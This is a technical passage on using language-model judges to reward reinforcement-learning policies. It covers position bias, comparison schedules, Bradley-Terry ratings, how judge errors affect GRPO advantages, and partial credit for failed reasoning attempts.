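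Position bias does less damage in training than these figures suggest, as long as the responses are shown in random order. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 30% of cases and is right in all the others. The better response comes first half the time, so the judge picks it in 70% + 15% = 85% of comparisons. The bias weakens the signal and adds noise, but it doesn't favour any kind of response. In Yu's test with corrupted labels, position bias lowered the final score only from 262 to 250. The bias would favour some kinds of response if the order depended on their content. For example, if the shorter response always came first, a bias towards the first position would train the policy to write less.

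### Training judges by reinforcement learning

When the better response in a pair is already known, a judge's choice can be checked, so the judge can be trained with a reward for choosing correctly. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models as judges this way, using GRPO on 22,000 pairs. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one that had failed to reach the known answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, they had a model respond to a distorted version of the request and used that as the worse response.

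The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A stricter consistency reward gives 1 only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed its choice on 44% of pairs when the order changed. Training with the basic reward on both orders reduced this to 37%, and training with the consistency reward reduced it to 29%. Consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, rose from 30% to 39% with the basic reward and to 44% with the consistency reward. The accuracy of individual verdicts was between 58% and 59% with either reward, so the consistency reward did not improve it.

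Xu and colleagues change how GRPO computes advantages so that training can correct a judge's position bias. A judge that always picks the first response is right every time the better response comes first and wrong every time it comes second. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate problems, so both groups have zero variance and the bias goes uncorrected. Xu and colleagues sample 16 verdicts for each order and also compare all 32 with one another. For this judge, the pooled average reward is 0.5, so right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, which discourages relying on position. They add this pooled advantage to the usual one within each order, because the pooled advantage alone did not improve accuracy on JudgeBench.

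They used this method on CompassJudger, an existing judge with 7 billion parameters, and called the result J4R. The table splits their results into pairs the judge got right in both orders, pairs on which its choice changed with the order, and pairs it got wrong in both orders. The last column estimates how often a single verdict would be right if the order were random, counting each changed choice as half right.

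| Test and judge | Right in both orders | Choice changed | Wrong in both orders | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, before training | 49.1% | 31.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| JudgeBench, J4R | 56.9% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, before training | 37.7% | 31.4% | 30.9% | 53.4% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R | 45.0% | 19.5% | 35.5% | 54.8% |

Xu and colleagues built ReasoningJudgeBench from 1,483 pairs covering mathematics, multi-step questions, specialised subjects and everyday reasoning. On both tests, consistent accuracy rose by more than 7 points, but the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders also rose, by more than 4. A training run that uses one verdict per pair would therefore gain only about 1.5 points of accuracy. The swap test can reveal guessing, but a judge that passes it may still be consistently wrong.

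Asking the same judge several times helped more. A majority vote over 30 verdicts raised J4R's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 57% to 65%. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes the judge makes every time, and it multiplies the compute needed for each comparison.

Another limitation for a cold start is that these training pairs gave the judges no practice at deciding which of two wrong responses is more promising. Xu and colleagues paired correct responses with incorrect ones and removed questions on which the sampled responses were all right or all wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues' mathematics pairs also contain one correct response each. The tests don't measure how well the judges compare two wrong responses either, and this would be hard to measure because no final answer shows which one is better.

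### Do more accurate judgments train better policies?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured the accuracy of judges and also the quality of the policies trained on their judgments. Their judges were pointwise, and the questions were open-ended ones in medicine and science. For each question, the judge checked a response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the response met. Zhang and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure:

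- The judge gave either a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
- It wrote an explanation before the verdict, after it, or not at all.
- It assessed one criterion per call or the whole list at once.

Two small policies were trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per question and a judge with either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters. The accuracy of true/false verdicts was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. A separate 120-billion-parameter model graded the trained policies.

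They also measured how well the rewards separated the attempts, using the tie rate, which is the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. If six of eight attempts get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 54%, but the group is not uniform, so it still provides a training signal.

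The clearest gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training appeared when the 20-billion-parameter judge switched from true/false verdicts to scores. Its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, yet the policies did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to scores separating attempts that would tie under true/false verdicts, and the tie rate did fall in every setting. But the gains are small, and the accuracy figures for verdicts and scores are not fully comparable, because a score close to the reference score received partial credit.

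In other comparisons, the more accurate judging methods also tended to produce better policies. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the most accurate judgments in five of eight settings and the best policies in 12 of 16. When a weak judge explains first, an inaccurate explanation may lead it to the wrong verdict. Assessing all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave better policies in only six of 16.

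Ties did not reliably predict the outcome either. In one medical setting, dropping the explanation raised the uniformity rate from 6% to 39%, but the final policy was just as good. The policies in this study also earned varied rewards from the start, so they could lose some groups and still learn. If a policy always fails, its attempts receive different rewards only when the judge distinguishes between them.

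A low tie rate can also be misleading for a pairwise judge. A judge that picks A or B at random never calls a tie, so it will usually give the attempts different rewards, but those differences are unrelated to the attempts' quality. A developer needs to know both how often the judge separates failed attempts and how often it ranks them correctly.

### A stronger model, the policy itself or a rival

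The judge can be a stronger model, the policy itself, or another policy training alongside it. JudgeBench allows a rough comparison of the first two. The pairs these studies used each contain one right and one wrong answer to the same question, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so when GPT-4o judged them it was like a policy judging its own attempts. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the right answer in both orders on only 50% of the pairs. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, reached 84%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%.

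A stronger judge is therefore the safest choice when the policy is weak. It can detect errors that the policy cannot, and it may not need a reference answer. But a developer with a stronger model could instead use it to write worked solutions for the policy to imitate, so using it as a judge has to be more useful than that. The judge may also reward steps that the policy cannot yet build on, as the strong provers in the graph search may have done.

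Using the policy as its own judge requires no second model, and the judge may improve as the policy does. At the start of training, though, the judge is weakest on the problems where its feedback is most needed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose size is one researchers often choose for a policy, judged correctly in both presentation orders on 39% of JudgeBench and 30% of ReasoningJudgeBench. A policy that judges itself may also approve its own mistakes, because the false belief that led to an error can make the error look correct. A reference answer would help it recognise a correct attempt, but if every attempt is wrong, the answer alone does not show which came closest.

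Training can make such a model a better judge. Xu and colleagues' method raised the same Qwen model's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench to 52%. But the training pairs have to include correct responses, which a policy in a cold start can produce only on easier problems. Xu and colleagues took some of theirs from models with 70 billion parameters or more.

A rival policy might avoid some of these shared blind spots, since a model with different training may make different mistakes. The JudgeBench results suggest that this difference is not enough. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B, from another company, judged GPT-4o's answers correctly in both orders on 49% of the pairs, about as often as GPT-4o did. Two weak policies judging each other would both start with unreliable verdicts, and each could learn to exploit the other's mistakes. The arrangement looks more promising if one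 policy can already solve some problems that the other can't, because it can then recognise at least some of the other's errors.

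## Turning verdicts into a reward

GRPO requires a numerical reward for each attempt, but a pairwise judge compares two attempts at a time. The training procedure must therefore specify which attempts to compare and how to convert the verdicts into rewards. When the judge is often wrong, these choices affect how much of each update reflects the quality of the reasoning rather than chance.

### Win rates and ranks

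The simplest method compares every attempt with every other and uses each attempt's win rate as its reward. This is the share of its matches that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose there are four attempts. A beats B, C and D; B beats C; D beats B; and C and D tie. A wins all three of its matches, so its win rate is 1. B wins one of three (0.33), C has half a win (0.17), and D has one and a half (0.5).

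GRPO treats these win rates like any other reward. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.312, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.312, or about 1.60. B gets −0.53, C gets −1.07 and D gets 0. If all four attempts had ended in wrong answers, rewards from an answer checker would have given each an advantage of 0.

The mean win rate is always 0.5 because every match awards exactly one point. So unless all the win rates are equal, some attempts gain probability and others lose it, however good or bad the group is as a whole. A's advantage of 1.60 means only that the judge preferred A to the other three.

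The verdicts in this example are slightly inconsistent. D beat B and B beat C, so one would expect D to beat C, but the judge called a tie. Win rates average over such inconsistencies, but they can't resolve a complete cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all three have the same win rate.

In *Think When You Need*, Yang, Lin and Yu (2025) score an attempt by adding a fixed number of points, α, for each win and subtracting α for each loss. With a judge's verdicts, this score gives the same advantages as the win rate, because it is the win rate multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. GRPO cancels both constants when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

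On mathematics problems, Yang, Lin and Yu compare attempts by correctness and length instead of using a judge. A correct attempt beats an incorrect one, a shorter correct attempt beats a longer one, and two incorrect attempts score nothing against each other. To handle groups where every attempt is correct or every attempt is incorrect, they add one imaginary correct attempt and one imaginary incorrect attempt to the comparisons. This doesn't help in a cold start, because every real attempt loses α points to the imaginary correct one, which leaves the real attempts with equal rewards and zero advantages.

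A reward can also use only the order of the attempts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train models on open-ended tasks such as planning trips, where no checker exists. They rank the group from 0 (best) to N − 1 (worst) and set the reward to

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1).

In the example, the order by win rate is A, D, B, C. The table compares the two kinds of reward.

| Attempt | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | Rank reward | Advantage from rank |
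|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.60 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.33 | −0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.17 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |

Ranking turns D's neutral result into a positive one and widens the gap between C and D, which the judge could not tell apart. Ranking also produces the same set of advantages for every group of a given size, whether the best attempt won easily or by luck.

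### Which attempts should meet?

Comparing every pair among N attempts takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, which is 28 for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen. Since this number grows with the square of N, many methods skip some of the matches.

Zhou and colleagues use all pairs in one version of their method and a "live" schedule in another. In the live version, the judge compares each attempt, as soon as it is complete, with up to three earlier ones: the current best, worst and median by win rate. A group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 matches, because the second attempt has one opponent, the third has two, and the last five have three each. The schedule also reduces waiting, because the judge works while the policy is still writing other attempts, and the slowest attempt adds only three matches at the end instead of seven.

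In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental version of their model for English and eight Indian languages, in which they arranged 16 attempts in a ring and had the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 calls to the judge, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each attempt appears once as the first response and once as the second, which balances position bias.

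*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes the same schedule. The judge scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and an attempt's reward is the average of the scores from its two matches. The judge also ranks the two responses on a scale from 1 to 6, but this ranking affects the reward only if the scores are equal. If both responses get 3 and the ranking is 2, which favours the first, the scores become 4.5 and 1.5. Breaking a tie can therefore create a larger gap than a win by 4 to 3. Averaging scores also brings back part of the calibration problem of pointwise judging, since an attempt can gain from a generous score even in a match it loses.

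*ArenaRL* uses a seeded knockout. The policy writes one of the attempts by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the other attempts with this one to get a provisional ranking. The knockout then pairs the highest-ranked attempt with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, which keeps the best attempts from eliminating each other early. With eight attempts, the seeding and the knockout take seven matches each.

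*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write research reports. It runs knockouts without seeding and awards one point per win. With eight attempts, the final points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The four first-round losers tie, even if one of them was the second best and lost to the best. Repeating the knockout with new random pairings separates them, and each repeat takes seven more matches.

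The schedule with the fewest comparisons in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* picks a random attempt as the pivot and compares all the others with it. If the judge only named winners, a very weak pivot would lose every comparison and leave the other attempts tied. The paper's judge gives scores, so it can still separate them.

| Schedule | Matches | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
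| Three knockouts with random pairings | 3(N − 1) | 21 | 45 |
| Live, with three opponents | 3N − 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 |
| Ring | N | 8 | 16 |
| Random pivot | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |

The table counts matches, but some methods make two judge calls per match. *ArenaRL* and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* show the judge every pair in both orders, so comparing all pairs of eight attempts takes 56 calls.

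A well-chosen schedule can skip matches with little loss in the trained policy's performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a policy with groups of eight attempts under five different schedules and compared its travel plans with reference plans. The policy's plans won 32.9% of the decided comparisons after training with all pairs and 32.5% with the seeded knockout. Comparing each attempt only with the one generated by always choosing the most probable token gave 27.8%. A knockout that started from random pairings and eliminated an attempt after its second loss gave 30.2%, using as many matches as the seeded one. Zhou and colleagues' live schedule also did about as well as all pairs in training.

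*Tournament-GRPO* reports an even better result for knockouts, but its scores vary too much to rank the schedules. After one pass through the training data, policies trained with one, two, three and four knockouts scored 42.4, 51.0, 52.3 and 46.3 on a test of research reports, while all pairs scored 46.3. After the second pass, the knockout scores were 50.2, 53.0, 47.8 and 55.0, and all pairs scored 50.6. The policy trained with three knockouts went from the best of the four knockout scores to the worst, which suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was both the training judge and the final grader, so the scores may partly reflect how well the policies learned its preferences.

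Running fewer matches doesn't reduce training time in proportion, either. In the same experiments, a single knockout needed a quarter as many judge calls as comparing all pairs, but took two thirds of the training time, 60 hours against 89. Later rounds of a knockout can't start until the earlier ones have finished. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the recipe of *Nemotron 3 Nano* but returns from the ring to all pairs, citing the quality of the training signal.

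### Do forced choices guarantee a signal?

The judge of Raj and colleagues can't call a tie, but a group can still have zero variance, contrary to their claim that ruling out ties "prevents zero-variance groups". If each attempt in the ring beats the next one and the last beats the first, every attempt has one win and one loss, so all the win rates are 0.5 and all the advantages are zero. The same happens with averaged scores if the winner gets 4 and the loser 3 in every match, because every attempt then averages 3.5.

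Such a cycle is very unlikely in a large ring because every win must run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. Even if the judge decided every match by a coin flip, the probability would be 2/2^16, or 1 in 32,768, with 16 attempts, compared with 1 in 8 with four. Raj and colleagues' reward also has terms for using the right script, avoiding repetition and limiting the length of the reasoning, which could break a tie for reasons unrelated to answer quality. In a run that mixed judged problems with automatically checked ones, all of their judged groups had some variance.

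Their claim therefore nearly holds in practice, but since it nearly holds for coin flips too, it is no assurance of good verdicts.

### Estimating strength from an incomplete schedule

Raw win rates are fair when every attempt has faced the same opponents. In an incomplete schedule, an attempt that faced only the best of the group and lost has the same win rate, 0, as one that faced only a mediocre attempt and lost. The live schedule has this problem too, because early attempts have fewer available opponents and the current best and worst are compared far more often than the rest.

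Zhou and colleagues correct for this with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from paired results. It gives each attempt i a strength b_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sigmoid(b_i − b_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_i − b_j)).

Two equally strong attempts each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger attempt a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best predict the observed results, so a win over a strong opponent raises an attempt's strength more than a win over a weak one.

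Take four new attempts, E, F, G and H, and suppose that the judge makes only three comparisons. E beats F, E beats G, and F beats H. G and H have each lost their only match, but G lost to E, which also beat F, while H lost to F. Fitting the model as Zhou and colleagues do, with each win counted in full, gives these results:

| Attempt | Result | Win rate | Fitted strength | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
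| E | beat F and G | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| F | beat H, lost to E | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| G | lost to E | 0 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| H | lost to F | 0 | −0.65 | 0 |

The last column rescales the strengths so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This rescaling has practically no effect on the advantages here, because GRPO's normalization would undo it. But it matters in *Tournament-GRPO*, which adds a separate reward of 1 for following the required format and so needs the two rewards on comparable scales.

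The first of three additions to the fit is soft outcomes. A win counts as γ and a loss as 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1, while a tie always counts as 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the model fits a win as a 90% chance of winning instead of a certainty, so a single match suggests a lead of at most about 2.2 in strength. Soft outcomes make no difference when the reward is the plain win rate over all pairs, because they shrink every win rate towards 0.5 by the same factor.

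Zhou and colleagues also mirror each match. When i beats j with a score of γ, they add an entry in which j scored 1 − γ against i. This keeps the two sides of the record consistent but adds no new judgment, because the judge sees the pair only once. In the fit, mirroring counts every result twice. The random order in which the judge sees the two attempts, not the mirroring, protects against position bias.

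The third ingredient is a penalty on extreme strengths, equal to half the sum of their squares. Without it, and with wins counted in full, an unbeaten attempt would have infinite strength, because a higher value would always fit its record better. With the penalty, if two attempts have been compared only once, and only with each other, the winner has an estimated 74% chance of winning again.

The penalty, which pulls strengths towards zero, can distort the ranking when matches are scarce. Suppose attempt M beats W but loses to two strong attempts, while W also beats two weak ones. With a very small penalty, the fit puts M above W, in line with their direct match. With the penalty actually used, W comes out slightly ahead (0.13 against −0.13), because W has won two of its three matches and M only one. The penalty thus moves the ranking partly back towards the raw win counts that the model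 was meant to correct. The live schedule makes such uneven matchups less likely, since most attempts meet a strong, a weak and a middling opponent.

### What judge errors do to the advantages

A Bradley-Terry fit can correct for an uneven schedule, but not for wrong verdicts. The effect of wrong verdicts is easiest to calculate for a group of N attempts in which one is better and the other N − 1 are equally good. Suppose the judge compares all pairs, picks the better attempt with probability q in each of its matches, and picks at random between the others.

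The better attempt's expected win rate is q. Each of the others wins half of its N − 2 matches against its equals and beats the better attempt with probability 1 − q, so its expected win rate is

((N − 2)/2 + 1 − q) / (N − 1).

Subtracting this from q gives the expected gap:

gap = N(q − 1/2) / (N − 1).

With eight attempts and q = 0.6, the gap is 8 × 0.1 / 7, or 0.11. Chance alone gives a win rate over seven matches a standard deviation of about 0.19, which is larger than the gap. The better attempt gets a positive advantage if it wins at least four of its seven matches, which happens 71% of the time. In the other 29% of groups, the update makes the better attempt less likely.

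**The effect of the schedule.** In a ring, the expected gap is still 0.11, because the better attempt wins each match with probability q and the group's mean is 0.5, as before. Each win rate is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, because it now comes from two matches. The better attempt wins both matches 36% of the time, wins one and gets no advantage 48% of the time, and loses both 16% of the time.

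Random errors of this kind average out over many groups, provided that the better attempts share something the policy can learn, such as checking a pattern on one more case. With all pairs, it takes about 14 groups of eight before the average gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. With a ring, it takes about 48 groups. Both schedules use roughly 384 judge calls, but under these assumptions the ring needs three and a half times as many attempts from the policy. The ring makes sense if judging takes most of the compute, and all pairs if generating attempts does.

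The judge's accuracy matters more than the comparison schedule. Yu's judge is right on 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes (q = 0.53). At that accuracy, the expected gap shrinks to 0.03, and comparing all pairs would take about 160 groups to reach the same threshold.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, even an unsure judge produces full-sized updates. In any group with unequal rewards, the squared advantages average 1, whether the rewards differ because of the quality of the reasoning or because of chance.

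*ArenaRL* raises this problem as an objection to pointwise scores. If a judge gives four similar attempts 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, the differences may be only noise, but the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that when a judge scored the same attempts repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different attempts did. They propose ranking the attempts instead, which helps to the extent that the judge compares more accurately than it scores. But ranking amplifies the remaining errors in the same way, since even a random order gets the full range of rewards from 0 to 1.

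The size of the advantages is therefore poor evidence that a judge is helping. Zhou and colleagues show that their live method gives nearly all attempts a non-zero advantage, and that its advantages are the largest on average among the methods they tested. They interpret this as denser and stronger credit for good reasoning. But if a judge compared eight attempts in pairs and picked each winner by coin flip, every attempt would still get a non-zero advantage, because without ties no attempt can win exactly half of its seven matches. The advantages would average about 0.8 in size, compared with 0.66 when a checker finds one correct attempt in eight. The trained policy solved more problems, which is better evidence for their method.

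Some changes to the normalization can limit the amplification. In one training run, Raj and colleagues set a minimum of 0.05 for the standard deviation used as the divisor, so that tiny differences in reward could not produce full-sized updates. In the example with four pointwise scores, this would reduce the largest advantage from 1.41 to 0.2. It would not affect random win rates over all pairs of eight attempts, because their standard deviation is typically around 0.19, which is above the minimum.

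Leaving out the division would do somewhat more. If a judge ranks eight attempts without contradicting itself, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Coin-flip verdicts give a standard deviation a little under 60% as large, so without the division they would also produce smaller updates. Raj and colleagues left out the division when training the judge, to avoid magnifying small differences in how well its scores were calibrated, but kept it when training the policy.

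**Consistent bias.** Averaging over more groups doesn't cancel errors that consistently favour the same kind of response. Suppose all eight attempts are equally poor, but one is longer, and the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. The formula again gives an expected gap of 0.11, now in favour of the longer response, and this preference becomes distinguishable from noise after the same 14 groups. Comparing more pairs or training on more groups then trains the policy more reliably to write longer responses.

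## Giving credit to reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

Rewarding the failed attempts a judge ranks highest brings the policy closer to a correct answer only if the ranking reflects qualities that lead to correct answers.

### What makes one failed attempt better than another?

The quiz problem from the first section has a short solution. If r of the ten answers are right, and e of those come directly after a wrong answer, the final score is 6r − 10 − 2e. For each r, e can be anything from 0 to the smaller of r and 10 − r. That makes 36 combinations, but some give the same score, so there are only 27 different scores.

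An attempt that finds the 36 combinations but overlooks the duplicates would answer 36. It is one step from the solution, while response B in the first section, which answered 20, had hardly begun. A judge that ranked them by distance from the reference answer, 27, would wrongly prefer response B, because 20 is closer to 27 than 36 is. Distance is more useful when the answer is an estimate that gradually improves as the method does.

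A sound first half is a better reason to prefer an attempt, provided the policy can build on it. Suppose 10% of attempts open with the right formula, 5% of those reach the correct answer, and all other attempts fail. The success rate is then 0.5%, and about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If training raises the share of attempts that open with the right formula to 50%, the success rate becomes 2.5%, and about 18% of groups contain a success for the answer checker to reward. But if the policy can never finish from that opening, writing it more often doesn't raise the success rate until the later steps improve. The same is true of choosing a useful method that the policy cannot yet carry out.

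Progress therefore means an increase in the policy's chance of finishing correctly. Sound steps can leave that chance unchanged, for example by restating the problem or proving a fact that doesn't help solve it. A flawed step can raise the chance if it introduces the right method with an error that the policy usually corrects later.

### Testing for progress by resampling

VinePPO estimates the policy's chance of success from a chosen point by letting it continue from there several times. The same estimates can test a judge. If a judge has found a real error, the policy should succeed less often when it continues from text that includes the error.

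In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran this test with a judge their company had built from a 27-billion-parameter language model. The judge reads a problem and one attempt, split into at most 30 steps. It estimates the probability that each step contains the first error, and the probability that there is no error. It writes no reasoning and has no access to the reference answer. To reduce position bias, it scores the options in two orders and averages the results.

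The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Before training, it failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH problems (15%). Agnihotri and Kapoor classified 1,758 problems as hard because the policy solved them in at most three of eight attempts. For each of 800 failed attempts at hard problems, they had the policy continue four times from just before the step the judge had flagged and four times from just after it. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen steps and with steps flagged using the original language model's ordinary next-token probabilities.

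| Who chose the step | Success from before it | Success from after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% | −0.6 points |
| Original language model | 10.6% | 6.1% | 4.4 points |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 13.3% | 6.9% | 6.4 points |

Including the step their judge flagged roughly halved the success rate, while including a random step made no real difference. On the 668 attempts in which both models flagged a step, the drop was 1.6 points larger for their judge's step than for the other model's (95% interval 0.1 to 3.1). A judge's reading of a failed attempt can therefore provide information about the policy's chances of success, even without a reference answer.

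These averages don't establish that every flagged step was an error. Four continuations also reveal little about any single attempt, because at a success rate of 13.3%, all four fail more than half the time. If the policy cannot finish a problem from any point, both rates are zero and the test can't be used to evaluate the judge, even though these are the problems where a judge is most needed.

### Which tokens get the credit?

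A pairwise judge would presumably prefer the attempt that answered 36 to the one that answered 20. Training then makes every token of the preferred attempt more likely, including those that treat the 36 combinations as 36 different scores.

A judgment of where the first error falls could be more selective, by rewarding the steps before the error and discouraging the error itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead condense it into a progress score, the expected share of steps that come before the first error. For an attempt with n steps, where q is the judge's probability,

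progress = q(no error) + Σ q(first error at step k) × (k − 1)/n.

Suppose the attempt that answered 36 has four steps, and the judge assigns an 80% probability to the first error being in the third step and 20% to there being no error. The attempt's progress score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.6. GRPO uses this score as part of a single reward for the whole attempt, so the mistaken step gets the same credit as the two good ones. The score also measures soundness more than progress. An attempt that restates the problem in three steps and then picks a hopeless method in the fourth would get 0.75.

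*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attempt for each step of a known solution it reaches. A language model first extracts a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points, from a reference solution. The training procedure cuts each attempt into chunks. After each chunk, a judge reads everything written so far and counts the points reached, and the chunk's reward is the increase in that count. For the quiz problem, the points might be the formula, the range of e, the removal of duplicates and the answer 27.

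| Signal | Judge's decision on the attempt that answered 36 | Tokens that get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Better than the attempt that answered 20 | All of them equally |
| First error, as a progress score | Probably in the third of four steps | All of them equally |
| Reference points, by chunk | First point in chunk 1, second in chunk 2, no more after that | Those in chunks 1 and 2 |

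Only the first of these signals is pairwise. The other two are still relevant to pairwise judging because they test, without the complications of matches and win rates, whether judged reasoning contains anything a failing policy can use.

### Training on judged progress

Agnihotri and Kapoor first trained the policy on all 5,584 problems, with the judge's probability that the final answer was correct as the only reward. They had calibrated this probability on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. After 100 steps, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer checker gave 76.9%, a difference of 0.1 points (interval −1.5 to 1.75). Random rewards gave only 72.8%, so the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

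They then trained three policies for 50 steps on the 1,758 hard problems. The first received the ordinary outcome reward. The second, the "reference-free" one, received a reward based only on the judge, where c is the judge's probability that the answer is correct:

reward = c + (1 − c) × 0.5 × progress.

With c at 0.2 and progress at 0.6, a failed attempt gets 0.44. The third policy's hybrid reward was 1 for an answer the checker accepted and 0.5 × progress otherwise. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, on its hardest level and on two years of the AIME.

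| Reward | MATH500 | Level 5 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% | 44.8% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Answer checker | 75.3% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 9.2% |
| Judge only | 74.1% | 48.9% | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| Checker plus progress | 75.7% | 52.1% | 12.9% | 13.1% |

The next table gives the differences in points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | MATH500 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
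| Judge only, against before training | +1.9 (0.2 to 3.8) | +4.1 (−0.2 to 8.4) |
| Judge only, against answer checker | −1.2 (−2.9 to 0.5) | −1.7 (−5.8 to 2.4) |
| Checker plus progress, against answer checker | +0.4 (−1.3 to 2.1) | +1.5 (−2.4 to 5.4) |

The judge-only reward helped, but less than the checker did, both on MATH500 and on the training problems, where the judge-only policy ended at 19.6% and the checker-trained policy at 23.0%. Agnihotri and Kapoor regard this shortfall as real, although the intervals for the differences include zero. They attribute it to the judge's overconfidence, since it gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct and only 17% were. They had calibrated the judge on answers of mixed difficulty, and they suggest recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled hard ones.

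Overconfidence that raises every reward in a group by the same amount would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The more likely problem is the narrow gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers, which were 0.73 and 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from the checker. The model became more accurate by more reliably solving problems it could already solve. The share of MATH500 problems it solved at least once in four attempts was 85.2% before training and 85.0% after.

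The hybrid reward is the more direct test of partial credit. During that run, the policy failed every attempt in 42–51% of the groups, and the progress score provided a signal there that the checker could not. Even so, the resulting policy performed almost the same as the one trained with the checker alone, and it scored slightly lower on the training problems (21.6% against 23.0%). Its best result was on the two AIME sets combined, where it was the only policy to improve significantly on the starting model (by 2.7 points, interval 1.0 to 4.7), but its difference from the checker-trained policy was again not significant.

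One possible reason is that partial credit was small. Progress scores on failed attempts had a standard deviation of 0.19, so the rewards varied by roughly 0.1, compared with 0.33 when one of eight attempts succeeds under the checker. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not divide by the standard deviation, so groups with only failures influenced the update only weakly. Dividing would have strengthened their influence but also amplified the judge's errors. The runs were also short, with one random seed each and a single small policy. Judging the failed attempts raised the time per step from about four minutes to eight.

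### Rewarding the steps of a known solution

Fu and colleagues' method helps the judge more by letting it compare an attempt with the points of a correct solution. The reward also has to allow for other correct solutions. An attempt can solve the quiz by listing reachable scores question by question, without using the formula with r and e. If it got no credit for the formula, a failed attempt that followed the reference could score higher than this correct one. The method therefore gives an attempt credit for all the points if it reaches the correct final answer.

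With this rule, Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies under their reward are the same as under the outcome reward, as long as some policy always solves the problem. The proof does not cover policies that don't always solve it. If there are ten points to reach, a policy that always reaches nine and never finishes averages 9 under their reward. A policy that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches none averages 5, but it scores higher under the outcome reward.

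Their theory also explains why chunks should get separate rewards. Suppose a solution needs n points, and the policy reaches each one with probability p once it has reached those it depends on. With an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of that ratio, as 1/p^n. For p = 0.5, this is about a thousand attempts for ten points and a million for twenty, ignoring constant factors. If each attempt gets one reward for the number of points reached, the ratio typically falls only as 1/√n. If each chunk gets its own reward, the ratio does not shrink with n when the points come one after another, and it grows when they are independent.

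Fu and colleagues tested this on text without natural divisions by training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a collection of generated word problems whose length they could control. Each attempt had four chunks, and a small Gemini model was the judge. The columns show success rates for problems whose shortest solution paths have lengths of 8, 16 and 24.

| Reward | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
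| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each chunk | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one reward per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
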